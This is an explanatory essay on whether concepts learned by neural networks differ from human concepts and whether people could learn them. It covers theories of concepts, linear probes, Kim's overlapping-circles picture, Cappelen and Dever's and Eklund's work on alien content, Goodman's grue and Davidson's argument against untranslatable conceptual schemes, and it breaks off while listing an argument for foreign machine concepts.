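# Do Machine-Learned Concepts Differ from Human Concepts, and Can People Understand Them?

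## What a concept is, in a person and in a trained model

Machine learning trains a computer program to perform a task by adjusting it on examples, rather than having someone write out the rules. The result is called a trained model. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units. To perform its task, a model must treat some inputs alike and others differently, and for the most part nobody specifies how it should group them. The examples may come with labels such as "bird" or "sweater", but the model learns during training any intermediate groupings it uses to arrive at those labels.

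Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how such groupings compare with human concepts. Whether people already have a given machine concept is a separate question from whether they could learn it. For example, no ancient Roman had the concept of an electron, but schoolchildren now learn it.

### Concepts in people

Someone who has the concept of a bird can classify an unfamiliar animal as a bird and infer that it probably flies and lays eggs, even if she has seen it do neither. She can also combine the concept with others to think of a bird that stole a sandwich, and tell a friend about it. In *Concepts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and report that this much is fairly uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is.

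An old answer was that a concept is a definition, as "bachelor" is "unmarried man". Very few such definitions have held up under scrutiny, and they don't explain some of what psychologists have found since the 1970s. For instance, people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. In prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments inspired, a concept is a set of properties that members typically have, and anything with enough of them counts as a member. A robin is then a much better example of a bird than a penguin is. The theory works best for quick judgements. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, despite its appearance. Combined concepts are also hard to explain this way, since "pet fish" brings bright colours to mind though neither "pet" nor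 "fish" does.

A second account identifies concepts with abilities. To have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Philosophers in this tradition, such as Michael Dummett, doubt that inner symbols explain anything, because an inner symbol would need interpreting just as a spoken word does. Their critics answer that abilities alone don't explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it can make sense to describe a chess computer as thinking it should bring its queen out early, even though nothing in its program has that content.

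The third account starts from what a word or thought refers to. Saul Kripke imagined discovering that another man had proved the theorem for which Gödel is famous. People who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, although the main thing they believed about him was false. Kripke argued that a causal link to the man, rather than a description in the speaker's head, fixes what the name refers to. Some philosophers have extended this to concepts in general. On this view, a child who believes that bats are birds has the concept of a bird but misapplies it.

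One concept may involve all of this, with a core that fixes reference and a prototype for quick sorting, as Margolis and Laurence have proposed. But the accounts require different evidence about a machine. A prototype theorist would check which examples the model treats as typical, and someone who thinks concepts are abilities would check what the model can do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take the third approach and look at the model's causal history. They add that existing theories of this type rely too heavily on features specific to humans and need to be adapted before anyone applies them to AI.

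### What a concept covers and how it picks it out

Suppose one person counts an animal as a bird if it has feathers, and a biologist does so if it descends from the last common ancestor of today's birds. They will agree about every living animal but disagree about a fossil dinosaur with feathers. Logicians call the set of things a concept covers its extension. The extension doesn't determine how the concept picks those things out. Gottlob Frege made this point about names. For example, "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, yet someone can be surprised to learn that they do.

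An image classifier that responds to the fine texture of plumage could agree with both people on every picture in a collection of ordinary wildlife photographs. But it would label a close-up of a feather duster "bird", while neither person would take the duster for an animal. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes similar possibilities for a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network might use the overall shape, cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, a knitted texture that reliably indicates sweaters but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to accompany sweaters only in that dataset. A high test score is therefore evidence that a network and people classify the test items similarly, but rather weak evidence of any further similarity.

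### Inside a neural network

A network's units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes its output to the next layer. Training searches for good weights by a method called gradient descent. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction.

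A neuron with a single weight can illustrate one training step. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3. The neuron outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.3, the output becomes 2.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, over many examples.

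Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that rates loan applicants. It has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. The same starting network could have learned to predict political affiliation or favourite films if it had been trained on other data. No programmer entered a category like "reckless spender", so if anything inside SmartCredit plays that role, it came from training to reduce error. Lucie, whose mortgage application the bank has turned down, points at a neuron in the middle of the network that has output 13,483 and asks what that number means, and the bank first replies that it means nothing by itself.

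A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer can serve as the coordinates of a point. Two neurons give a point on a plane, and 128 neurons give a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Researchers call this space the activation space.

Looking for concepts in a trained model one neuron at a time, the obvious approach, has not worked very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out the inner mechanisms of networks, describes neurons that respond strongly to several things with no connection that a person can see. A single concept can also be linked to many neurons. Freiesleben notes that an influential study of image classifiers linked as many as 37 units of one network to the concept "airplane", and that deleting supposedly meaningful units mostly did only modest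 damage to the network's performance.

Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, that is, for mixtures of neurons in fixed proportions. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to one another but for many more that are nearly so, and a network could use these to encode more properties than it has neurons, at the price of some interference. On what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, the activations *h* of a layer are roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

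*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …,

and projecting *h* onto one direction *φ* tells how strongly the corresponding property is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, on which some concepts are directions. Against the strong version, on which all of them are, there are by now a fair number of counterexamples, including properties that lie along curved surfaces in the space.

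In the sense that suits this question, a feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity, often a direction, that responds to some property of the input, whether or not anyone has a name for that property. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for representations that correspond to a concept people can interpret. That usage would settle part of the question by definition, because a machine concept foreign to people could never be a feature. Barez and colleagues also remark that concepts that matter to a model's computation but don't match human categories remain underexplored.

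### Probes

To test whether a property can be read from a layer's activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. As an example, we can use six pictures and an imaginary layer with two neurons.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| owl | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| penguin | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | −1 |
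| bat | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| lizard | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Neither neuron is a bird detector. The best cut-off on either one alone gets four of the six pictures right. A probe that gives the first neuron the weight 1 and the second the weight −1, and answers "bird" when the sum is above zero, gets all six. On a graph, the line along which the two activations are equal divides the birds from the rest, and the direction (1, −1) crosses that line at a right angle. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a "concept activation vector" in just this way. Given activations *h*ⱼ and labels *y*ⱼ (1 for examples of the concept, 0 for the others), one looks for the vector *c* and the constant *b* that minimise

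Σⱼ *L*(*y*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ · *c* + *b*),

where *L* is a measure of classification error. A picture of a gull with activations (5, 3) would score 2, and the probe would correctly answer "bird". A serious test needs many new pictures, since a line can separate six points by luck.

Researchers have used probes to read grammatical structure, facts about the world and the truth or falsity of statements from the inner states of language models, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). The paper stresses, however, that a probe measures whether information is available, and that the model may not use it.

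The toy layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the next layer only adds the two activations. For the robin, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3. If we change the robin's activations by hand to (1, 2), the probe's score falls from 1 to −1, so it no longer classifies the picture as a bird, but the sum is still 3. The network's output does not depend on the bird direction, even though the probe was right every time. Complex probes add to this risk. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites a warning that they may infer features the network does not use.

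Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes this distinction in an account of what it takes to represent something. An inner state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so makes its behaviour robust, and if the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works, but its owner uses it only to get around the streets. Freiesleben requires only that a part of the model become active when the concept is present, and that removing or altering that part change what the model does with the concept.

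Researchers can check the second condition by intervening. Yeh and colleagues describe a score, the fraction of a class's training pictures whose rating for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly along the concept vector. In the toy layer, with the sum as the rating, the bird direction scores zero. Barez and colleagues point out that moving activations this way can disturb several features at once, so a positive result also needs some care to interpret.

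Probes have another weakness that intervention does not fix. The labelled examples specify which things to separate, but not which property distinguishes them. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, a probe for "basketball" may have found "orange" instead. Building a probe also requires examples, which are hard to supply for a concept that no human has. Probing is therefore a good way to check whether a model has a familiar concept, but it is poorly suited to discovering what other concepts the model has.

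### Kim's two circles

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim (2023) drew what humans represent (H) and what machines represent (M) as two overlapping circles. She introduced the drawing with an example of a gap between two human cultures. The Korean word "Jeong" names something between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim said that to convey it properly, she would have to teach her listeners a good deal about Korean culture, which would expand what they know. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they do not share even such basics as having families.

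Some concepts lie in the overlap, and others only in H. M minus H, the concepts that machines represent and humans do not, has drawn the most interest. Kim complains that research on explaining AI, including her own earlier work, proceeded as though this region were empty. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts of this kind in the self-taught program AlphaZero. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They also include in M minus H new connections between concepts that people already have.

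The drawing is helpful, but it assumes we can tell when a human concept and a machine concept are the same. The classifier that finds birds by the texture of their plumage belongs in the overlap if we compare concepts by what they cover, but in M minus H if we compare them by how they pick things out. We also have to decide whose concepts belong in H. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that generous standard H keeps growing, and "smartphone" entered it within living memory. People may therefore still acquire a concept that is in M minus H today, though the philosopher Christopher Peacocke has argued that there may be concepts people will never acquire, because of their intellectual limits or because the sun will expand first.

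Drawing a region for M minus H, the concepts that machines have and humans lack, does not show that any such concepts exist. *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues for coining new words to talk about AI, starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. Schut and colleagues treat the existence of machine-only concepts as a hypothesis to test.

### Whether networks have concepts at all

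Some philosophers would object to the whole comparison. Florian Boge, whose view Freiesleben reports, holds that networks develop only "functional concept proxies". A proxy plays the role of a concept in inference in certain contexts, but it lacks the concept's meaning and its relations to other concepts. Many philosophers also require that a thinker be able to recombine concepts freely in deliberate thought. An image classifier may have a direction that represents birds well but no way of considering whether birds outnumber bats. The recombination requirement seems to me too strict to apply to every grouping worth comparing, but it does mark a real difference between a classifier and a person.

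Freiesleben and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks represent nothing beyond conditional probabilities. The best possible classifier depends only on how probable each label is given the input, and training pushes a network towards those probabilities. This seems right about what a network computes, but it explains less about how, since two networks could approximate the same probabilities using quite different groupings. Freiesleben's later chapter also cites the success of transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and need little new data. This success would be hard to explain if the network had picked up only the quirks of its first dataset.

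The dispute about language models is often over whether they process representations or merely look up memorised patterns. Yetman argues that representations drive at least part of their behaviour, but deliberately leaves open whether those representations are concepts.

A modest definition is enough for comparing people with machines. A concept is a reusable way of grouping things that its owner can apply to new cases and use in inference or action. The bird direction in the toy layer does not qualify, because nothing in the network uses it. A direction that carried over to new pictures and changed the output would qualify. The definition does not require consciousness, and neither does Yetman's notion of representation, whose standard examples in people, such as the mental map of a neighbourhood, need not be conscious. The definition also counts Boge's proxies as concepts. Someone who agrees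 with Boge can read "proxy" for "concept" in the case of machines, and still ask whether people have the corresponding concept and whether they could learn it.

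## What it would mean for a concept to be alien

Philosophers who write about alien thought usually mean something stranger than a concept that some people lacked, such as the concept of an electron, which the Romans did not have. They disagree about how strange it has to be. The content of a thought, a sentence or an inner state is whatever it expresses. Alien content is content that humans do not express or, in a stronger sense, cannot express. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have alien content. They describe much of the paper as exploratory, and their examples are imaginary or conjectural.

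### A missing name

Suppose lifespans in a community are falling and nobody can work out why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and GPS records of traffic. The system classifies one factor as crucial and lists a few things that have it: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure.

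The factor may be a disease that doctors have not yet detected. In that case people lack little more than a name for it, since they already have the concept of a disease and know how to study a new one. But the factor may instead fall outside the categories people use for causes of death, such as disease and violence, and investigators would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever count both cases as alien content, meaning content that people do not currently express, and call the first relatively innocuous.

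Even in the harder version, people know that the system sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as a predicate such as "poisonous" does. Investigators could therefore collect examples and try to learn the category from them, much as children learn the word "dog". This might fail, because a list of the things in a category may not reveal how the system picks them out.

### Grue

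The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is easy to define but very odd to use. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain future time, say the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before then.

| Object | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|
| green emerald, first observed in 2020 | yes | yes |
| green emerald, first observed in 2041 | yes | no |
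| blue sapphire, first observed in 2020 | no | no |
| blue sapphire, first observed in 2041 | no | yes |

Nothing changes colour in 2040. An emerald that someone has already seen can stay green for ever, and it will stay grue too.

The problem arises when we make predictions. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, describes the ordinary inference that because a thousand emeralds have all been green, all emeralds are green. If this form of argument is good, we can equally conclude that all emeralds are grue, since the same thousand have all been grue too. An emerald first dug up in 2041 will then be blue. The observations fit both generalisations, so to learn from experience we need a way to tell which predicates we may project onto new cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains.

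Whether "grue" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. It may seem artificial to us because its definition mentions a date and joins two colours with "or". Suppose an object is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial for the same reasons, because she would have to define it as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*".

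Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have projected it far more often. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this answer does not solve the problem. In any case, entrenchment depends on how people have spoken, so it would not lead a trained model to favour our predicates unless the training data consist of human speech or human labels. A grouping that looks jumbled to us may be simple for a network, and vice versa.

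In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Eklund calls a predicate "grue-like" if it seems disjunctive by nature, and not just because we describe it with an "or". He thinks there could clearly be languages with such predicates, including some that people couldn't learn in practice. But he objects to calling a language alien on these grounds. He puts Cappelen and Dever's unknown factor in the same class as grue, because in both cases the system applies a predicate to objects, as English speakers do with "green". Eklund reserves "alien" for languages that differ from ours in structure, that is, in the kinds of meaning their expressions have.

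This is partly a dispute about a word, but the distinction also matters in practice. If a machine concept works like a predicate, we know what learning it would mean, because a person who had learned it could say which new things it applies to. If the concept's structure is itself foreign to us, it is unclear even what learning it would mean.

### Maps and signals

The sentence "Lucie is tall" contains a name, which picks out a person, and a predicate, which attributes a property to her. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that makes maps instead of sentences. A map need not contain names or predicates, or anything that works like "not" or "every". Suppose the designers let the system revise its own methods to make better maps. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, then switches to a non-Euclidean geometry. Later it merges spatial, temporal and political relations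 into one layout, where each symbol has meaning only in relation to the others. Eventually people might not recognise the results as maps, or as representations of anything.

Each step in this story is easy enough to accept, but the last product may no longer represent anything. Eklund points out that a system could also use unfamiliar kinds of expression alongside familiar ones. If the map-maker still labelled towns with names, for example, readers could start from those names.

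Content without truth conditions would be stranger still. A sentence's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it would be true, so "It is snowing in Oslo" is true if it is snowing in Oslo. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the outputs of GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent English, might lack truth conditions, if they mean anything at all. An output might instead express a constraint on probabilities. To take a simple case, a signal's whole meaning might be an instruction to treat snow as twice as likely as rain. Following the instruction could turn out well or badly, but no weather would make the instruction true.

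Human speech may already contain utterances that lack truth conditions. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it. Some philosophers, called expressivists, think that moral statements work rather like "ouch" and express an attitude, such as disapproval of murder, without describing it. Eklund concludes that a lack of truth conditions need not be very strange. He would find it more alien if a system's outputs described things much as ordinary statements do but still had no truth conditions.

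Others would rule out such languages. Donald Davidson wrote that unless we understand predication, we do not understand how any sentence works. David Lewis wrote that an account of meaning with no treatment of truth conditions is not an account of meaning. Eklund replies that both seem to rely on what familiar languages are like. A community might, for instance, care whether its statements have proofs, and a statement's meaning would then lie in what would prove it. Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't. This is fairly weak support, and he admits that critics may be able to challenge every example proposed so far.

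### Strange surfaces and familiar ones

In the short popular article *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund recalls a language without nouns from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Its speakers say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" to report that the moon rose above the river. Eklund remarks that the language is odd but still uses verbs, a category we know well.

His longer paper has an example that looks even less like a language, in which sentences consist only of predicates, such as "mortal senile wise". If, by convention, the speakers use such a string to state that something has all the properties listed, the sentence means that something is mortal, senile and wise, which anyone can say in English.

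A language devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo is harder to judge. All its symbols belong to one category, and a string of them corresponds to a set of possible worlds (ways things could have been). The whole string has truth conditions, but its parts neither name nor describe things. They work more like the numbers in a pair of coordinates. Eklund suggests that matching strings with possibilities is easy and may not be enough to make the strings represent anything, and that even if they do, the difference from English may again be superficial.

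Language models present the opposite risk, because they write in ordinary English. Cappelen and Dever warn that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Eklund connects this with an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who defends the view, associated with Noam Chomsky, that children learn to speak with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Neural networks learn with general-purpose methods, so if that view is right, a model's sentences might look like English but have quite different underlying structure. Eklund stresses that this is speculation, since a general-purpose learner could pick up exactly the structure that English has. He sees less reason to expect a familiar structure in a language that AI systems developed for themselves.

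### Davidson's argument

The more extreme cases all assume that a system could represent the world in ways that cannot be translated into any human language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that we cannot make good sense of this idea. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that gives order to experience. One of his examples was the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that Hopi contains a metaphysics so different from ours that the language cannot be calibrated with English. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

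His argument against a wholly untranslatable scheme runs roughly as follows.

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, and people whose languages translate into each other can share a scheme. A completely different scheme would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To claim that some activity is such a language, we need a way to recognise it as a language without translating it.
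3. The tests that philosophers have offered come down to two. Either a language *organises* something, namely reality or experience, or it *fits* that something.
4. Organising does not work as a test. Nobody can organise a closet except by arranging the things in it, and nobody can organise nature without picking out the things it contains. If the speakers pick out the same things as we do, we have the common ground that translation needs. The same goes for experience, which we would have to divide into events such as stubbing a toe.
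5. Fitting does not work either. For a theory to fit all possible evidence, past, present and future, is just for the theory to be true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a good theory of truth for German, say, must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the first.
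7. We therefore have no test that would identify a language we could not translate, and no clear idea of what such a language would be.

A chain of translators does not solve this problem. Suppose Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If he told us he was, we would wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

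Davidson then turned to languages that we can partly translate. An interpreter who starts from nothing can at best find out which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and this depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat. He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word differently. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, the second explanation is more likely. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. Disagreements only show up against that background of agreement, and no evidence can force us to attribute those that remain to different concepts instead of different beliefs. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. He thought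 it equally wrong to say that all speakers share a single scheme.

For our purposes, the argument is weakest where it moves from what we could recognise to what could exist. A scheme that nobody could identify might still exist, unless we accept Davidson's view that this description has no clear sense. The argument also shows less than it may seem to. Eklund does not think it shows that every sentence must contain a predicate, and Davidson allowed that one language may have predicates that match none in another. He wrote that we can understand such a gap because the two languages deal with the same objects and most of the surrounding translation succeeds. His argument is therefore compatible with both grue and the unknown factor behind falling lifespans.

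### Two replies

Cappelen and Dever answer a possible defense of the translation method that Davidson developed from W. V. Quine's work. A defender might claim that the method always yields some translation, in which case no content would be beyond our reach.

Their first reply is that the method may find no match. We might see that a creature was acting intelligently and sorting objects into categories, yet find that none of our categories divided the objects the same way. For instance, it might always separate the same pebbles from the rest, though we had no word for what those pebbles shared. Davidson had already conceded something close to this about individual predicates. The reply refutes the claim that every category has a human counterpart, but it doesn't show that a whole scheme could lack one.

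Cappelen and Dever's second reply, which they consider more important, is that the method may not apply to AI systems at all. Depending on the version, it needs a subject that has beliefs and desires, has knowledge, or at least acts rationally. They think current AI systems have nothing like desires, and have only states that resemble beliefs by analogy. SmartCredit, their imaginary credit-scoring network, does not accept any sentence as true, so an interpreter cannot apply the principle of charity to it.

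Davidson could accept all this and draw a different conclusion. He held that speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, so a system without them would not be speaking, and the question of its conceptual scheme would not arise. If having concepts requires having a language, such a system would have no concepts. On the more modest definition of a concept as a reusable grouping, SmartCredit could have concepts without being a speaker. Cappelen and Dever also qualify their own reply by noting that people build AI systems to serve human desires, so something like translation may still be possible if we look at a system's role in human affairs.

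I think Davidson's argument still counts against sweeping claims that a machine's entire way of representing the world is foreign to us. Anyone who makes such a claim has to support it with evidence about what the machine does, and describe that evidence in human terms. Cappelen and Dever have shown that individual categories can lack a human counterpart, and that failure to interpret a system as a speaker does not rule out its states having content. But they then need to explain why those states have any content at all.

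### What makes a state mean what it does

In Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible*, SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank can easily explain that the number means her credit is very poor, but Lucie then asks, "What makes it mean that?" This question belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives words and other representations their meanings. Kripke's causal account of names is one metasemantic theory.

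Most such theories were made for people. One view, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, is that an utterance gets its meaning from what the speaker intends to communicate. Another is that meaning is whatever best makes rational sense of how a speaker's perceptions lead to actions. Neither applies directly to a system that has no intentions and does not perceive or act. Cappelen and Dever at first adapted the human theories, but they now take seriously the possibility that no single theory will cover both people and AI systems, and that some systems have an alien metasemantics.

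GPT-3, for example, learned from huge quantities of text, much of it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its sentences might mean what the same sentences mean in English, because the conventions of English fix the meanings of both. But the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text might also help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". Cappelen and Dever offer no evidence that it does, and they admit that we may be unable to fully grasp how this would work.

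They defend the general idea by arguing that human metasemantics could have been different. Names refer through their causal history partly because we treat that history as relevant. If speakers ignored it and always deferred to the description in their heads, names would refer differently. Eklund agrees that the details could vary, but he thinks any creature might need some connection to the surrounding world to have meaningful thoughts.

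A model's concept can get its meaning in an alien way (an alien metasemantics) without having alien content. When a diagnostic network labels a scan "malignant", its output could mean exactly what a doctor means by the word, even if that meaning came from training on labelled scans and not from any intention or convention. Conversely, a network could acquire a content that people lack in a familiar way.

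Eklund doubts that we need AI to see that theories of meaning are too closely tied to human beings. He cites Davidson's example of Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by chance and is molecule-for-molecule identical to a human being. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on a theory that bases content on evolution, he would have no thoughts, which is hard to believe. In one respect Swampman is a better example than a computer, because he is so obviously like us. A sceptic can always say that AI systems have no contents and that we merely find it convenient to talk as if they did.

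### The pet rock

Cappelen and Dever themselves raise the objection that if meaning can arise in unfamiliar ways, it may seem that anything can mean anything. In their example, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth replies that the rock has no beliefs, belongs to no community with linguistic conventions and has no place in a causal chain of uses. Alex answers that these are requirements for people. For rocks, he says, the position of the quartz crystals matters, and this rock has a cluster at the upper left.

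Cappelen and Dever agree that Alex's answer is hopeless, and compare the case to a recession. Creatures with no banks, jobs or money could still suffer a recession if they bartered and the bartering declined. But it would make no sense to say that for them a recession is a time when everybody needs a haircut, because a recession is a kind of slowdown in economic growth, and only something that bears on growth can count as one.

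Content works the same way. If content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives a state its content must explain why the state has those truth conditions and not others. A system's different responses to snow and sunshine begin to explain this, but Alex's rock has no such responses, since it has the same crystals in the same places in all weather.

This answer doesn't apply to content without truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever then ask what contents are for, and require an alien metasemantics to assign contents that can play a similar role. They imagine an AI system that guides the world economy, and suppose that the contents of its outputs are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. Those contents would depend on the simulated games the system plays and on how stock market indices react to its outputs. We would call them contents because they help us make sense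 of the system as something we can assess by how well it guides the economy.

Meta-metasemantics is the study of why one thing rather than another determines meaning, and Cappelen and Dever accept that there could be infinitely many further levels. Eklund finds this suspicious because it suggests that each fact about meaning rests on an infinite series of others. He would prefer one general theory of what determines meaning, with the theories for particular languages as special cases. The case against the pet rock seems to hold on his version too, since a general theory can also require that contents play some role.

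Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about actual AI systems. Such systems lack the appetites and fears that we share with a lion, but they tell malignant tumours from benign ones, and people made them to draw distinctions that matter to people. Cappelen and Dever call them "fundamentally different, but not alien". Their argument is more convincing for a system's final outputs, which its designers specified, than for the groupings a network forms on the way to those outputs, which nobody chose for their usefulness to people.

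### Alienness as a matter of cognition

In his book *Alien Structure*, Eklund argues that human language can describe alien structure but cannot present it the way an alien language would. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that the real difference is in what speakers can understand.

Richardson starts from a trick that Eklund had considered. Suppose angels speak an alien language that includes the word "flurg". We can introduce our own word, "F", and declare that it refers to whatever the angels call "flurg". If this works, we can talk about anything the angels can talk about. Eklund replied that we would not be representing it in the same way. For example, "Socrates is wise" has separate parts for a person and a property, which a single letter with the same meaning would lack.

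Richardson disputes the point about the letter. He suggests that we could let the crossbar of "A" stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for wisdom, and take the joining of the two to mean that Socrates is wise. The letter would then have the same structure as the sentence. In principle, we could also introduce words that copy the structure of alien expressions, though he concedes that this may be impossible in practice. A critic could fairly object that saying a word has some structure does not give it that structure.

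Even if the trick succeeds, a person who has introduced "F" can know that the angels use "flurg" for a certain thing but still does not think what an angel thinks on hearing the word. Richardson distinguishes indirect understanding, which is knowing (or believing or perceiving) that an utterance has a certain meaning, from direct understanding, which is believing or entertaining the content itself. He defines a language as alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental resources that people do not use to directly understand human languages, or requires using the usual resources in a fundamentally different way.

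For example, imagine a language that people can understand only by forming mental images. People can form mental images, but suppose they do not need them to understand English or Korean. The imagined language would be alien on Richardson's definition, but people might still learn to understand it. He calls facts "ineffable" if people cannot conceptually represent them even in principle. Anything ineffable for us is also alien, but much that is alien need not be ineffable.

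Richardson's distinction is useful for thinking about machines because it explains why labelling a direction in activation space, as we did with "F", is not the same as understanding it. It also lets psychologists investigate part of the question, by studying what mental resources people have and which of them they use for language.

The difficulty comes when Richardson extends the definition from languages to the world. He calls a feature of reality alien if one can mentally represent it *only* with unfamiliar resources. Finding an unusual mechanism in a network is not enough to establish this, because people might arrive at the same concept in some other way. For example, a classifier might recognise sweaters by comparing thousands of pixels at once, which no person can do, while people recognise the same sweaters by their sleeves.

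### Sorting the cases

These distinctions suggest a test for any concept that researchers claim to have found in a machine.

| Classification | What to check |
|---|---|
| Unnamed | People can learn the category from examples or a short description, and then find it a sensible way to group things. |
| Unnatural to us | People can apply the rule, perhaps with a checklist, but the members seem to have nothing in common, and nobody would think of extending the category to new cases. |
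| Structurally different | Any description of the form "this thing has that property" leaves out something that the model represents and uses. |
| Unlearnable | After good teaching and enough practice, people still cannot apply the concept to new cases or reason with it, and there is an explanation of what they lack. |

The first two classifications depend on who is learning and when. "Smartphone" would have been an odd category in 1900, and a category that people need a checklist to apply today might seem natural after long use. The last classification can overlap with either of the middle two. A predicate might be too complicated for anyone to learn, and people might learn to read a map that contained no predicates.

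These claims also require different evidence. To show that a concept is structurally different, researchers would have to identify what the ordinary description leaves out, change it inside the model and see whether the output changes. Strange-looking activations are not enough, because they can encode familiar content. One group's failure to learn a concept is not enough to show that it is unlearnable. Surprise is no guide to either claim, because a program can arrive at an unexpected move, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, by weighing considerations that its opponents already know.

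Suppose investigators study a hundred examples of the factor behind the falling lifespans and then try to classify a hundred new cases. If they succeed and can see what the cases share, the factor only needed a name. If they succeed but have to check every case against a long list of conditions, the factor is unnatural to us. If they fail, the factor may be unlearnable, but the examples may also have been badly chosen, and the investigators should try better ones before giving up.

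## Does learning purely from data make a concept foreign to human thought?

People can only find out whether they can learn a particular machine concept, such as the factor behind the falling lifespans, by trying. Some writers nevertheless think we can form an expectation beforehand from how networks learn. Training only reduces a network's error, and they would find it surprising if such a process arrived at the concepts people happen to have. The opposing view is that people also learn a great deal by keeping whatever works, and that what they learn this way is still human.

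At best, arguments based on how networks learn mostly support the claim that nobody has a given machine concept yet, not that nobody could learn it.

### The case for foreign concepts

Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Training rewards a network only for results. A grouping survives because it helps to reduce the error, whether or not it makes sense to anyone.
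2. For most tasks, many different groupings would reduce the error about equally well.
3. People settled on their own groupings partly because they have bodies and purposes and need to talk to one another. A network has no body, no such purposes and nobody it needs to talk to.
4. So nothing pushes a network towards human groupings in particular.
5. Its groupings will therefore mostly differ from ours, and any match would be a coincidence.

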